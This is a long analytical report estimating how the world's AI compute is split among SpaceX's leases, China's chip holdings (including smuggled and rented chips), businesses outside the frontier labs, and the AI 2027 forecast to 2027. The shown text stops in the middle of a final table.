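These payments already make up most of SpaceX's AI revenue, which nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, overtaking revenue from Starlink, its satellite internet service (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Cape Fear Advisors calculate that one customer, which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.0 billion that quarter. According to their *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), Anthropic reported spending the same amount on short-term compute, so SpaceX may have supplied nearly all of it.

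### What is left for Grok

The companies have disclosed the fees for most of these leases but the number of chips for only some. Under the June terms, Anthropic was to get about 325,000 GPUs. Colossus 1 has 230,000, so about 95,000 must be in Colossus 2. The 325,000 GPUs are equivalent to about 516,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had around 1.4 million H100 equivalents (H100e) by mid-2026, and that 1.1 million of these were left for SpaceXAI after subtracting Colossus 1. Subtracting Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 as well leaves just under 0.9 million, or about 63% of SpaceX's total. That would still be more than the lab had in December.

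The later leases reduce this further, but SpaceX is also adding chips. Epoch AI (2026) projects that Colossus 2 will grow to 1.82 million H100e by early 2027, which would bring the total with Colossus 1 to 2.1 million. Google's lease takes about 280,000 of that, and Reflection's fee would pay for about 45,000 at the price Google agreed to.

Anthropic's share has to be estimated from its payments. The June terms come to about $3.30 per H100e-hour, while Google agreed to pay about $4.50. At those prices, the additional $1.85 billion a month would pay for another 0.56 million to 0.77 million H100e, giving Anthropic a total of 1.1 million to 1.3 million. SpaceXAI would be left with 0.5 million to 0.7 million, a quarter to a third of SpaceX's chips. That is about as much compute as SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025, although SpaceX's total would have more than tripled since then.

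This calculation is rough and could change considerably depending on who the unnamed customer is. If that customer isn't Anthropic, its $1.11 billion a month would pay for at least another 0.34 million H100e, leaving SpaceXAI with less than 0.4 million. That would be very little for a company training its next model, and SpaceX wrote in its listing documents that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The unnamed customer seems more likely to be Anthropic, which signed or amended several agreements with SpaceX between May and October.

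SpaceX could also take the chips back fairly soon. Either side can cancel the two Anthropic agreements with 90 days' notice once their fixed periods end, in January and March 2027. Google's agreement can be cancelled on the same notice after December 2026. SpaceX told US regulators in June that it could easily rent Anthropic's capacity to someone else or use it for its own models. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. More than 1 million H100e could therefore move from Anthropic's total to SpaceXAI's by June 2027 without anyone buying new chips.

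## How much compute do China and other states have?

A country's share of the world's AI compute can mean the share of chips located on its territory, owned by its companies, used by its companies, or controlled by its government. If a Gulf state's national cloud company buys 100,000 AI chips, installs them at home and rents them all to a US lab for five years, the chips count toward the Gulf state's total by location and ownership, but toward the United States' total by use.

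It is harder to say which government controls the chips. The Gulf government could seize them or cut off their power, but it can't run its own models on them while the lease lasts. The US government neither owns nor uses them, but it could have stopped the purchase by refusing an export licence.

Real leases can involve even more countries. The British cloud company Nscale rents out over 2,000 of its Nvidia chips in Norway to a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026).

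### What Chinese companies own

According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that has fallen over time and is smaller than that of any one of the largest US hyperscalers. For this figure, Epoch AI counts the chips that Nvidia and AMD sold legally in China, most of them slower versions that comply with US export controls, and every AI chip that Huawei has sold.

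ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, breaks these sales down by chip, mostly using Epoch AI's data:

| Chips in China | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 101,000 |
| AMD | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
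| Total | 3.2M | 1.16M |

That is 5.8% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide. Epoch AI's own total is probably slightly lower, because its median estimate of Nvidia's legal sales is 400,000 H100e, while the table uses 441,000.

H100e is a poor unit for some of these chips. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's speed but a lot of memory bandwidth, and Zakaria thinks it may be better than the H100 at inference. If so, the table understates how many users China's H20s can serve. The table may also overstate what Huawei's chips can do, since Epoch AI warns that their real performance may not match their rated speed.

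The estimate also leaves out at least nine smaller Chinese chip designers, which together account for about 204,000 H100e, according to Zakaria. The largest is Alibaba's T-Head, with 470,000 chips equivalent to 70,500 H100s. Including all nine would raise China's share by about one percentage point.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI lists smuggled chips separately from China's official total. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so smugglers may have brought in more compute than China bought legally and made itself.

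Epoch AI combined two methods. One starts with chips that disappeared outside China. Allegations in court cases and news investigations cover the diversion of about 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for almost 90% of that. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

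Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected roughly a quarter of all diversion. It also discounts allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

The other method starts with dealers inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by each dealer's annual sales, which could be about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then adds chips that buyers import without a dealer, and gets a median of 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI gives the first method more weight, but the combined median is closer to the second method's because both distributions have a long upper tail, and averaging random draws from them raises the median.

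The two methods roughly agree, but their ranges are so wide that their agreement isn't strong evidence. The first depends heavily on the detection rate, which Epoch AI chose partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had detected 80% of diversion, the estimate would be about a third as large.

Zakaria's estimate is lower, at 452,000 H100e. He estimates fewer chips than Epoch AI (378,000, compared with 466,000), but the estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells. Both draw on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), so they aren't independent. CNAS (2025) estimated that smuggling provided between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%.

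It now looks more likely that some of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. Epoch AI had allowed for the possibility that none did. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates over suspected diversion of chips to China (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). Days later, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwells in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder (*Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026).

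### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them. Until November 2026, US rules generally allowed them to rent Nvidia's best chips in other countries. Zakaria estimates that they had access to about 1.03 million H100e this way, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. He assigned a range to each known project, then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The most important known project is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses through Oracle.

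Some of the leases are public:

- Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, equivalent to about 38,000 H100s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).
- ByteDance has a Blackwell cluster in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, with hardware that probably cost over $2.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.
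- Tencent plans to rent about 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia from Nscale. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) puts the value of all Nscale's deals with Chinese companies at about $3 billion.

The two Tencent deals total only about 53,000 H100e, so most of the million depends on projects with less certain chip counts. Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) found that Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100e from US cloud companies, but gave no central estimate. The upper bound would be almost half the world's compute, so it mostly reflects how little the cloud companies disclose.

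Zakaria argues that chips in foreign data centres are unsuitable for large Chinese training runs because of long delays in communicating with China. This seems doubtful, because chips in the same cluster exchange data with each other, and only the instructions and results have to cross a border. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

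On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many US companies. BIS (2026), the agency that enforces export controls, wants to stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipments. Nscale's Chinese leases are now under review.

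If the rule works, Chinese companies could lose a third of the compute they use:

| China, end of 2025 | H100e | Cumulative total | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei | 1.16M | 1.16M | 6% |
| Other Chinese chip designers | 0.20M | 1.37M | 7% |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 0.66M | 2.03M | 10% |
| Chips rented abroad (Zakaria) | 1.03M | 3.05M | 15% |

China's share was therefore about 10% by location and 15% by use. Zakaria's own total is 2.8 million H100e because he uses his lower estimate for smuggling. His range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e would be 9% to 24% of the world's compute.

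A second ChinaTalk analyst, Nick Corvino, estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also got about 2.8 million. He and Zakaria didn't compare figures until they had finished. But Corvino describes his method as involving more "vibes-based guessing" than Zakaria's, so the close match is probably partly luck.

A possible official figure comes from a reader's comment under Zakaria's article, which cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. If this refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, between the totals with and without smuggled chips. If it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it equals 0.8 million.

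### China's share of new compute

China's share by location may have fallen in 2026. In August, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that China was getting less than 10% of new AI compute and the United States about 70%. Patel measures compute in watts, which makes China's share look larger because Chinese chips do less computation per watt. *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's future in AI, calculates from Epoch AI's data that China's official share is about 11% in gigawatts but about 5% in H100e.

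Patel's figure appears to exclude chips in Malaysia and elsewhere but include smuggled chips, since he says China still relies on them. Counting smuggled chips would raise China's share of the existing stock, measured in watts, to roughly 14%. If China is getting less than 10% of new watts, that share is falling.

China is short of chips more than of buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centres of all kinds in China, more than a fifth of the world total, compared with 56 in the United States. It also forecasts that Chinese hyperscalers will double the capacity they lease abroad between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 gigawatts, not counting the GPUs they rent from Western clouds. The new US rule could make that much harder.

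Patel expects China's own chip production to grow quickly from 2028. He thinks China will have at most 30 of the world's 200 gigawatts of AI compute that year, but could plausibly add 50 gigawatts in 2029. Because most of the added chips would be Chinese, he considers those 50 gigawatts equivalent to about 20 gigawatts of American chips.

### Counting supercomputers

Another way to estimate national shares is to look for the data centres themselves. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements, news reports and the Top500 list of supercomputers, and collected data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. To be included, a system had to use AI chips on a single campus and, when it opened, have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system.

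In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the AI supercomputer performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset, and China had about 15%. The United States had 850,000 H100e, China 110,000 and the European Union 50,000. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so the true totals would be five to ten times as high.

China's 15% is almost three times Epoch AI's ownership figure, partly because the dataset measures shares in 16-bit operations. The H100e figures use each chip's lowest available precision, down to 8 bits, and give China at most 11%. The dates also differ. Nvidia had to stop selling H20s to China in April 2025, while the world total grew by almost 60% in the second half of that year.

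Much of the remaining difference could come from gaps in the data. Google publishes little about where it installs its TPUs, so the dataset misses many of them and probably understates the US share. The dataset also includes Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese supercomputer with its own processors, which Epoch AI's count of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sales would miss. It assigns chips by location, so a smuggled chip in a known Chinese data centre counts towards China's total.

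China's share of the dataset rose to about 40% in early 2022 and then fell, but Pilz and colleagues don't know whether the rise was real or came from missing data.

They are more confident that the public sector's share has declined. Governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing performance in the dataset in 2019, but only about 15% in 2025. Companies' share rose from less than 40% to about 80%, and the rest had mixed ownership or funding. The performance of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold a year, while that of the leading private ones grew 2.7-fold. The largest public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus, equivalent to about 44,000 of Colossus's chips.

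The public sector's true share is probably well below 15%, because governments publish more about their computers than companies do. If the researchers had found every public system but only 10–20% of all compute, governments and universities would have owned 1.5–3% of the world's total. They can also rent from cloud companies, and a government can influence chips it doesn't own. In China, state-owned telecom companies own about a third of all data centre capacity, according to Everlyn and colleagues, but we can't infer from this who owns or uses the AI chips inside.

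### State-backed projects

Nvidia's reported sales to state-backed projects look much larger. Epoch AI reports that what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" made up 15% of its data centre revenue in 2025. Each percentage point corresponds to about 67,000 H100e, so these projects may have bought about 1 million in the first three quarters of that year.

Companies, not governments, own most of those chips. "Sovereign AI" is a marketing term for projects meant to improve a country's own AI capabilities. Epoch AI explains that governments usually promote these projects while companies own them. Many of the owners are neoclouds outside the United States.

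We can't tell who uses the chips from the customers' locations either. Nvidia says the main customers are in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. But Nscale is British and rents to ByteDance, and Megaspeed is Singaporean. Nvidia hasn't said whether it counts either company's purchases as sovereign AI.

### Europe, the Gulf and the forecast to 2031

In Europe and the Gulf, announced projects are much larger than what is running. *Europe 2031* lists AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts in Europe and forecasts that they will reach about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Existing and announced projects add up to almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, 37% of it in France. It also lists 5 gigawatts of announced projects in the United Arab Emirates and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, but doesn't estimate how much is running in the Gulf. Everlyn and colleagues count about 14 gigawatts for Europe,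 the Middle East and Africa together, but that includes ordinary data centres, so it can't be used to work out how much AI capacity the Gulf is running.

*Europe 2031* uses these lists to forecast each region's share. It bases the world total on Dean's forecast but assumes slower growth, reaching about 370 gigawatts in 2031. It checks this total against the supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. About 700 machines should exist by 2031, and if half their capacity went to AI, they could make 390 to 430 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 onwards.

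| Region | Recent share | Share in 2031 | Basis for the 2031 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | About 5% | Just over 5% | List of existing and announced data centres |
| China | About 11% | About 15% | Forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027 |
| Rest of the world, without the US | – | About 11% | Announced projects and judgement |
| United States | – | Just under 70% | Remainder |

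Europe's share rises to 8% in 2028 before falling again. That rise would require very fast construction. Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, doubling the roughly 30 gigawatts that *Europe 2031* counts at the start of the year. Europe's 2 gigawatts would then be just over 3% of the total, down from 5% now.

The largest announced projects in the rest of the world also fall short of its 11% share, which would be about 41 of the 370 gigawatts. Those projects, in the Gulf, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, add up to almost 24 gigawatts. Even if all of them went ahead, smaller projects in countries such as Australia, Malaysia and Japan would have to supply much of the difference.

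The forecast measures national shares in two different ways. Europe's share covers data centres in Europe, whoever owns them, while China's current share covers chips that Chinese companies own. A Microsoft data centre in Norway would count as European in this forecast but American in Epoch AI's ownership data. If US companies own many of the new data centres in Europe and the Gulf, they could own much more than 70% of the world's AI compute in 2031.

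## How much is left for businesses and everyone else?

At the end of 2025, the five largest US frontier labs were using about 38% of the AI compute running worldwide, which left about 62% for everyone else. That 62% is the world total minus the estimates for the labs, not a direct measurement, so any error in those estimates changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. For example, if Google gave DeepMind 2 million H100e rather than the estimated 1.58 million, everyone else had about 0.4 million less.

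### The subtraction

Epoch AI's median estimates for the five labs, from 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI down to 615,000 for SpaceXAI, add up to 6.13 million. How much that leaves depends on the deployment lag:

| World total, end of 2025 | Assumption | Left after the labs | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12M H100e | Chips take two quarters to install | 5.9M | 49% |
| 16M H100e | Chips take one quarter to install | 9.9M | 62% |
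| 20M H100e | Count every chip sold | 13.9M | 69% |

The 69% includes about 4 million H100e that nobody was using yet, because their buyers hadn't installed them.

The 49% is too low because a two-quarter lag would also reduce the labs' compute. At the slow end of Epoch AI's ranges, OpenAI would have about 1.44 million H100e, DeepMind 1.26 million and Meta's lab 0.84 million. Anthropic would have about 1.08 million if its Nvidia chips and TPUs were older too. With SpaceXAI unchanged, the five labs would total 5.2 million, leaving 56% of the 12 million for everyone else.

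Uncertainty about the labs' compute matters more. If the errors in the five labs' estimates are independent, they partly cancel, and combining them as the square root of the sum of their squares gives the labs 5.2 to 7.5 million H100e. That leaves everyone else 53% to 68% of the 16 million. Simply adding up the low ends and the high ends of the labs' 90% intervals gives too wide a range, 4.3 to 8.8 million, which would leave 45% to 73%. Each lab has a 5% chance of being below its low end, so with independent errors the chance of all five being that low is about 3 in 10 million.

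The errors aren't independent. A longer lag would lower several estimates at once, which widens the range. But DeepMind can't also use a TPU that Google rents to Anthropic, so an error in one lab's total can offset an error in the other's.

### What the remainder contains

Much of the remainder doesn't belong to ordinary businesses. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only US developers, so all of the compute that ByteDance, Alibaba and other Chinese companies use is in the remainder. So are Google's and Meta's recommender systems. Subtracting the parts for which there are estimates gives a rough idea of what is left:

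| Outside the five labs, end of 2025 | H100e |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies, including smuggled and rented chips | up to 2.85M |
| Google's and Meta's other internal uses | 1.57M |
| OpenAI's models run by Microsoft | up to 0.44M |
| Tesla | 0.12M |
| Everything else | about 4.9M |
| Total | 9.9M |

The figure for Chinese companies leaves out the smaller Chinese chip designers, as does the world total. Some of the chips in the Chinese figure may not have been running. The figure for Microsoft is Epoch AI's high estimate, although Epoch AI earlier gave an upper bound twice as large. Tesla disclosed its own figure, for September 2025, without explaining how it converted its chips to H100 equivalents.

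"Everything else" is therefore about 31% of the world's running compute. It includes every other company, university and government, as well as Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI work, which Epoch AI hasn't been able to estimate but thinks could be large.

Smaller US and European model developers probably account for little of the remaining compute. The forecasting site FutureSearch estimates that Reflection AI has 0.08 to 0.12 gigawatts. At FutureSearch's figure of 3.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is about 26,000 to 39,000 chips, or 65,000 to 98,000 H100e. The estimate is based on two contracts, one of which dates from June 2026. FutureSearch found no published chip counts for two other well-funded start-ups, Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs. The French developer Mistral has a cluster of 13,800 Blackwells, or about 35,000 H100e, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI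 Report Compute Index 2026* (2026).

Open-weight models may use more. Their developers publish the models' numerical weights, so any cloud company can run them for its customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, close enough for many business uses. Epoch AI lists open-weight inference among the likely uses of the remaining compute, along with models for images, video, biology and robotics, but does not estimate how much compute any of them uses.

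Some of the compute is also idle. A chip that a cloud company has installed but not rented out counts as running, and it is part of the remainder because no lab is using it. When Epoch AI checked its estimate for CoreWeave against the company's revenue, it assumed customers were using 80% of the chips.

### Three ways for a business to use AI

The remainder doesn't measure business use, because chips count as a business's own only if it rents or buys them. When a business pays a lab for access to a model such as Claude or Gemini, the chips that run the model count as the lab's.

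Businesses probably do much of their AI computing by paying for access to a lab's model. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using roughly 0.48 million H100e for inference, if it divided its chips the way it divided its compute spending. Epoch AI's central estimate for Gemini's business customers is 0.6 million. OpenAI used about 0.87 million for inference, but much of that served consumers. Even if all these chips had served businesses, the total would have been just under 2 million H100e. Counting them as everyone else's instead of the labs' would raise everyone else's share from 62% to 74%, so the true share is somewhere in between.

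Rented compute is harder to trace to businesses, because the labs rent from the same clouds. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. In the first quarter of 2026, 45% of its revenue almost certainly came from Microsoft and 20% from OpenAI. If CoreWeave's chips were divided in the same proportions, its other customers together had about 270,000 of its 781,000 H100e. Some of Microsoft's share may have reached businesses through its own cloud or gone to OpenAI.

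Nvidia reports sales to businesses that buy their own chips only as part of a larger group, "AI Clouds, Industrial and Enterprise". This group spent $47.5 billion in the quarter to October 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expects customers outside the hyperscalers to make up about half of its data centre business, Fortune (2026) reported in August. But she includes neoclouds and state-backed projects, so that share doesn't show how much ordinary companies buy.

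Most clusters that companies announce are small. Deutsche Telekom's industrial AI cloud in Munich has 10,000 Blackwells, equivalent to about 25,000 H100s, or 0.1% of the compute running in mid-2026. Air Street Press found only about 461,000 Hoppers in known clusters, while Nvidia had shipped 4 million by October 2025, so the count could be missing many corporate clusters. Announcements can also overstate the total. Of the roughly 2 million Grace-Blackwell chips (Nvidia's GB200 and GB300) in the projects that Air Street Press tracks, just under 5% were running by July 2026.

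### Are the labs crowding others out?

Everyone outside the five labs had two and a half times as much compute at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, although their share of the total fell from 79% to 69%. Epoch AI's estimates for the labs add up to 1.47 million H100e at the end of 2024. Subtracting the labs' compute from all chips sold leaves 5.4 million H100e for everyone else at that date and 13.9 million a year later.

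Rental prices suggest that businesses and everyone else still wanted more compute than they got. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Chips for rent without a contract had sold out. In May, Epoch AI estimated that GPU rental prices had risen about 30% and considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause.

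Short-term prices then rose much further. Ornn, a company that tracks what customers actually pay, publishes an index for each type of chip. Tunguz (2026), in *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks*, gives its figures for the spring, 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, those for September, and SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, those for November:

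| Ornn's price per chip-hour, 2026 | H200 | B200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | $2.03 | $2.31 |
| Late April | $3.15 | $4.95 |
| 7 September | $4.56 | $6.75 |
| Peak, 8–11 November | about $7.80 | about $9.95 |
| 23 November | $6.53 | $9.07 |

Even the four-year-old H100 became 22% more expensive to rent in the month to early September, reportedly because companies that couldn't get newer chips were renting it instead. Nebius, a smaller cloud company, raised its prices for rentals without a contract by 17–21% in October, according to Scott (2026).

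These increases mainly affect customers who rent for short periods, since a company with a three-year contract from 2025 still pays the old price. Price levels are also uncertain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that cloud companies advertised H100s at a median of $3.53 an hour in the same month that customers paid $2.74. But a fourfold increase for the B200 is far too large to be a difference in measurement.

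The supply of chips grew throughout, so demand must have grown faster. But some of the labs' demand comes from businesses. When a bank stops running its own model on rented chips and uses Claude instead, Anthropic needs more compute and the bank needs less. Higher rental prices therefore show that businesses running their own models face stronger competition for chips, but not that businesses as a whole get less AI.

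Ornn's prices for the B200 and H200 have been falling since those peaks, and its price for the newer B300 has been falling since mid-October. In late November, SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut the rent for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 per chip-hour to $10–12, about what Anthropic and Google pay for large ones. Small customers had been paying a premium because chips were scarce, and the cut removed most of it at SpaceX. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX is offering to new customers from early 2027 at about $5 per chip-hour.

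It is too early to call this a glut. Those 50,000 chips are about 2% of Anthropic's compute, and Anthropic has been renting more from SpaceX overall. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Musk replied that only deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters cost more. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, small customers are the ones benefiting. Parekh expects the new US limits on renting chips to Chinese companies to free up more capacity in the short term.

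Nvidia's sales are only weak evidence against crowding out. Nvidia said that customers outside the hyperscalers led its growth in the quarter to January 2026, when rental prices were rising. But under the customer definitions it adopted in August, sales to hyperscalers grew by about 21% from the previous quarter and sales to everyone else by about 24%. The gap shrank because Nvidia moved one company into the hyperscale group. If that company is SpaceX, as Munster believes, some of the purchases Nvidia originally counted outside the hyperscalers were for a frontier lab.

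The difference has been much larger since then. In the quarter to July 2026, sales to customers other than the hyperscalers rose 138% from a year earlier, while sales to hyperscalers rose 102%, according to S&P Global (2026). In the quarter to October, the increases were 195% and about 71%. Companies other than the hyperscalers can still buy chips, but many of them are neoclouds that rent computing power to the labs. Anthropic, for example, became a CoreWeave customer in April 2026.

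## How did the AI 2027 forecast project the split to the end of 2027?

Dean's compute forecast of April 2025 is the most detailed public projection of who will use the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's estimates for companies don't cover future years, and *Europe 2031* divides future compute only among regions. Dean gave each major company a share of the 100 million H100e that he expected to exist at the end of 2027. He also separated work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, from all other uses. In his figures, the share of the world's compute used by six AGI efforts rises from about 24% at the end of 2024 to about 77% at the end of 2027.

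Dean projected who would own the chips, and then how much compute each owner would keep for its own AI lab and how much it would rent to others.

### Turning budgets into chips

For 2025, Dean calculated how much compute the largest US buyers would add from their spending plans:

new compute = announced spending × share spent on AI servers ÷ cost per H100e

Microsoft, for example, had announced $80 billion. Dean assumed that 70% of it, or $56 billion, would go to AI servers. At $23,000 per H100e, that buys 2.4 million H100e.

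| | Announced for 2025 | AI servers' share, 2024 → 2025 | Spending on AI servers | Cost per H100e | New compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $80B | 55% → 70% | $56B | $23,000 | 2.4M |
| Amazon | $100B | 33% → 48% | $48B | $22,000 | 2.2M |
| Google | $75B | 42% → 58% | $44B | $20,000 | 2.2M |
| Meta | $65B | 50% → 54% | $35B | $22,000 | 1.6M |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | $30B, servers only | – | $30B | $23,000 | 1.3M |
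| Total | | | $213B | | 9.7M |

The announced budgets are the firmest of these inputs, but Microsoft's $80 billion was for the financial year ending in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). About half of that year fell in 2024, so some of the money probably paid for chips that Dean had already counted.

The cost per H100e is a reasonable extrapolation. Dean estimates that Microsoft paid about $39,000 per H100e in 2024 and Google only $22,000, because Google designs its own TPUs. Dean puts the cost of an H100 with its server at $40,000 and the cost of a Blackwell B200 at $50,000. The B200 is 2.5 times as fast, so it costs $20,000 per H100e. A company buying mostly Blackwells would pay slightly more than that on average.

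The share going to AI servers depends on judgement. The 2024 figures use Omdia's estimates of server spending, but Dean doesn't show how he arrived at the increases for 2025. If he had kept the four largest companies at their 2024 shares, the five buyers in the table would have added 7.8 million H100e in 2025 instead of 9.7 million. Dean expected the world to produce 11 million that year, which would have left 3.2 million for everyone else instead of 1.3 million.

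Dean calculated each company's total by adding its purchases to what it already owned. For the start of 2024, he chose values within ranges that Epoch AI had published, which were 150,000 to 600,000 H100e each for Microsoft and Meta and 400,000 to 1.4 million each for Google and Amazon. These ranges are wide, but they hardly affect the result for 2027. For example, Dean's figures imply that Microsoft started 2024 with about 300,000 H100e, and he expected it to have 18 million at the end of 2027.

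### Owners in 2027

For 2026 and 2027, Dean gave each owner a share and a reason for the change instead of repeating the budget calculation. The 2025 column below is derived from his figures rather than taken from his forecast. Each share is the owner's 2024 holdings plus its 2025 purchases, divided by the total of 19.5 million H100e.

| Owner | End of 2024 | End of 2025, implied | End of 2027 | Dean's reason for the change |
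|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 13% | 18% | 18% | Demand from OpenAI |
| Google | 21% | 20% | 18% | It already has a lot of compute, so it expands more slowly |
| Amazon | 16% (remainder) | 18% | 18% | Demand from Anthropic and its own AI work |
| Meta | 12% | 13% | 9% | Its mostly open models earn too little |
| xAI | 2% | 8% | 9% | AI revenue and Elon Musk's backing |
| A leading lab that builds its own data centres | 0% | 0% | 6% | Revenue of $50 billion a year by late 2026 |
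| Rest of the US | 18% | – | 9% | Larger buyers crowd it out |
| China's four largest AI chip owners | 9% | – | 8% | Export controls, partly offset by domestic chips |
| Rest of the world | 9% | – | 5% | Larger buyers crowd it out |
| Last three rows together | 36% | 22% | 22% | |

The 2027 shares add up to 100% and are very close to the shares that the 2025 budgets imply. Microsoft, Amazon and the smaller owners as a group keep the same shares. The main change after 2025 is that Meta and Google together lose about six percentage points and the self-building lab gains six. Smaller owners therefore lose share almost entirely in 2025, and much of that loss depends on the increases in the share of spending that goes to AI servers. If those spending shares had stayed at their 2024 levels, smaller owners would still have had 32% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

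The rest of the US goes from 18% of 8.5 million H100e to 9% of 100 million, so its compute grows about sixfold even though its share halves.

We can check some of the shares against Dean's price forecasts. He expected an H100e to cost about $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027. Microsoft would need another 14.5 million H100e after 2025 to reach its 18% share, at a cost of $220–290 billion over two years. That is at least double its 2025 rate of spending on AI servers. The self-building lab gets 6 million H100e for about $90 billion, or about $15,000 each, which matches the 2027 price.

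The 9% share for xAI is harder to match. Dean wrote that xAI's total hardware spending would reach around $100 billion by 2027. If he meant everything xAI had spent since the start of 2024, that money could buy only 5 to 6 million H100e, not the 9 million that the share implies. The share makes sense only if xAI spends about $100 billion in 2027 alone.

### From owners to users

Dean estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute from its costs. Its reported bill of $5.4 billion would pay for an average of 250,000 H100s at about $2.47 an hour. He assumed OpenAI added much of its capacity late in the year, which put it at 460,000 by December, 5.4% of the world total. He estimated that Anthropic had 360,000 H100 equivalents, many of them from a new cluster of 400,000 Trainium2s, and that xAI had 200,000.

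The AI 2027 forecast assumed that Google and Meta put 30% of their compute into AGI development and most of the rest into recommender systems. It also assumed that China used all the chips of its four largest owners (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) and half the chips in the "rest of the world" category, because so many of those were in Malaysia and Singapore. The four owners had 9% of the world's AI compute and half of the "rest of the world" category was 4.5%, which gave China about 14%.

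| User | End of 2024 | End of 2027 | Link to the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% | Rents, mainly from Microsoft, and owns some chips by 2027 |
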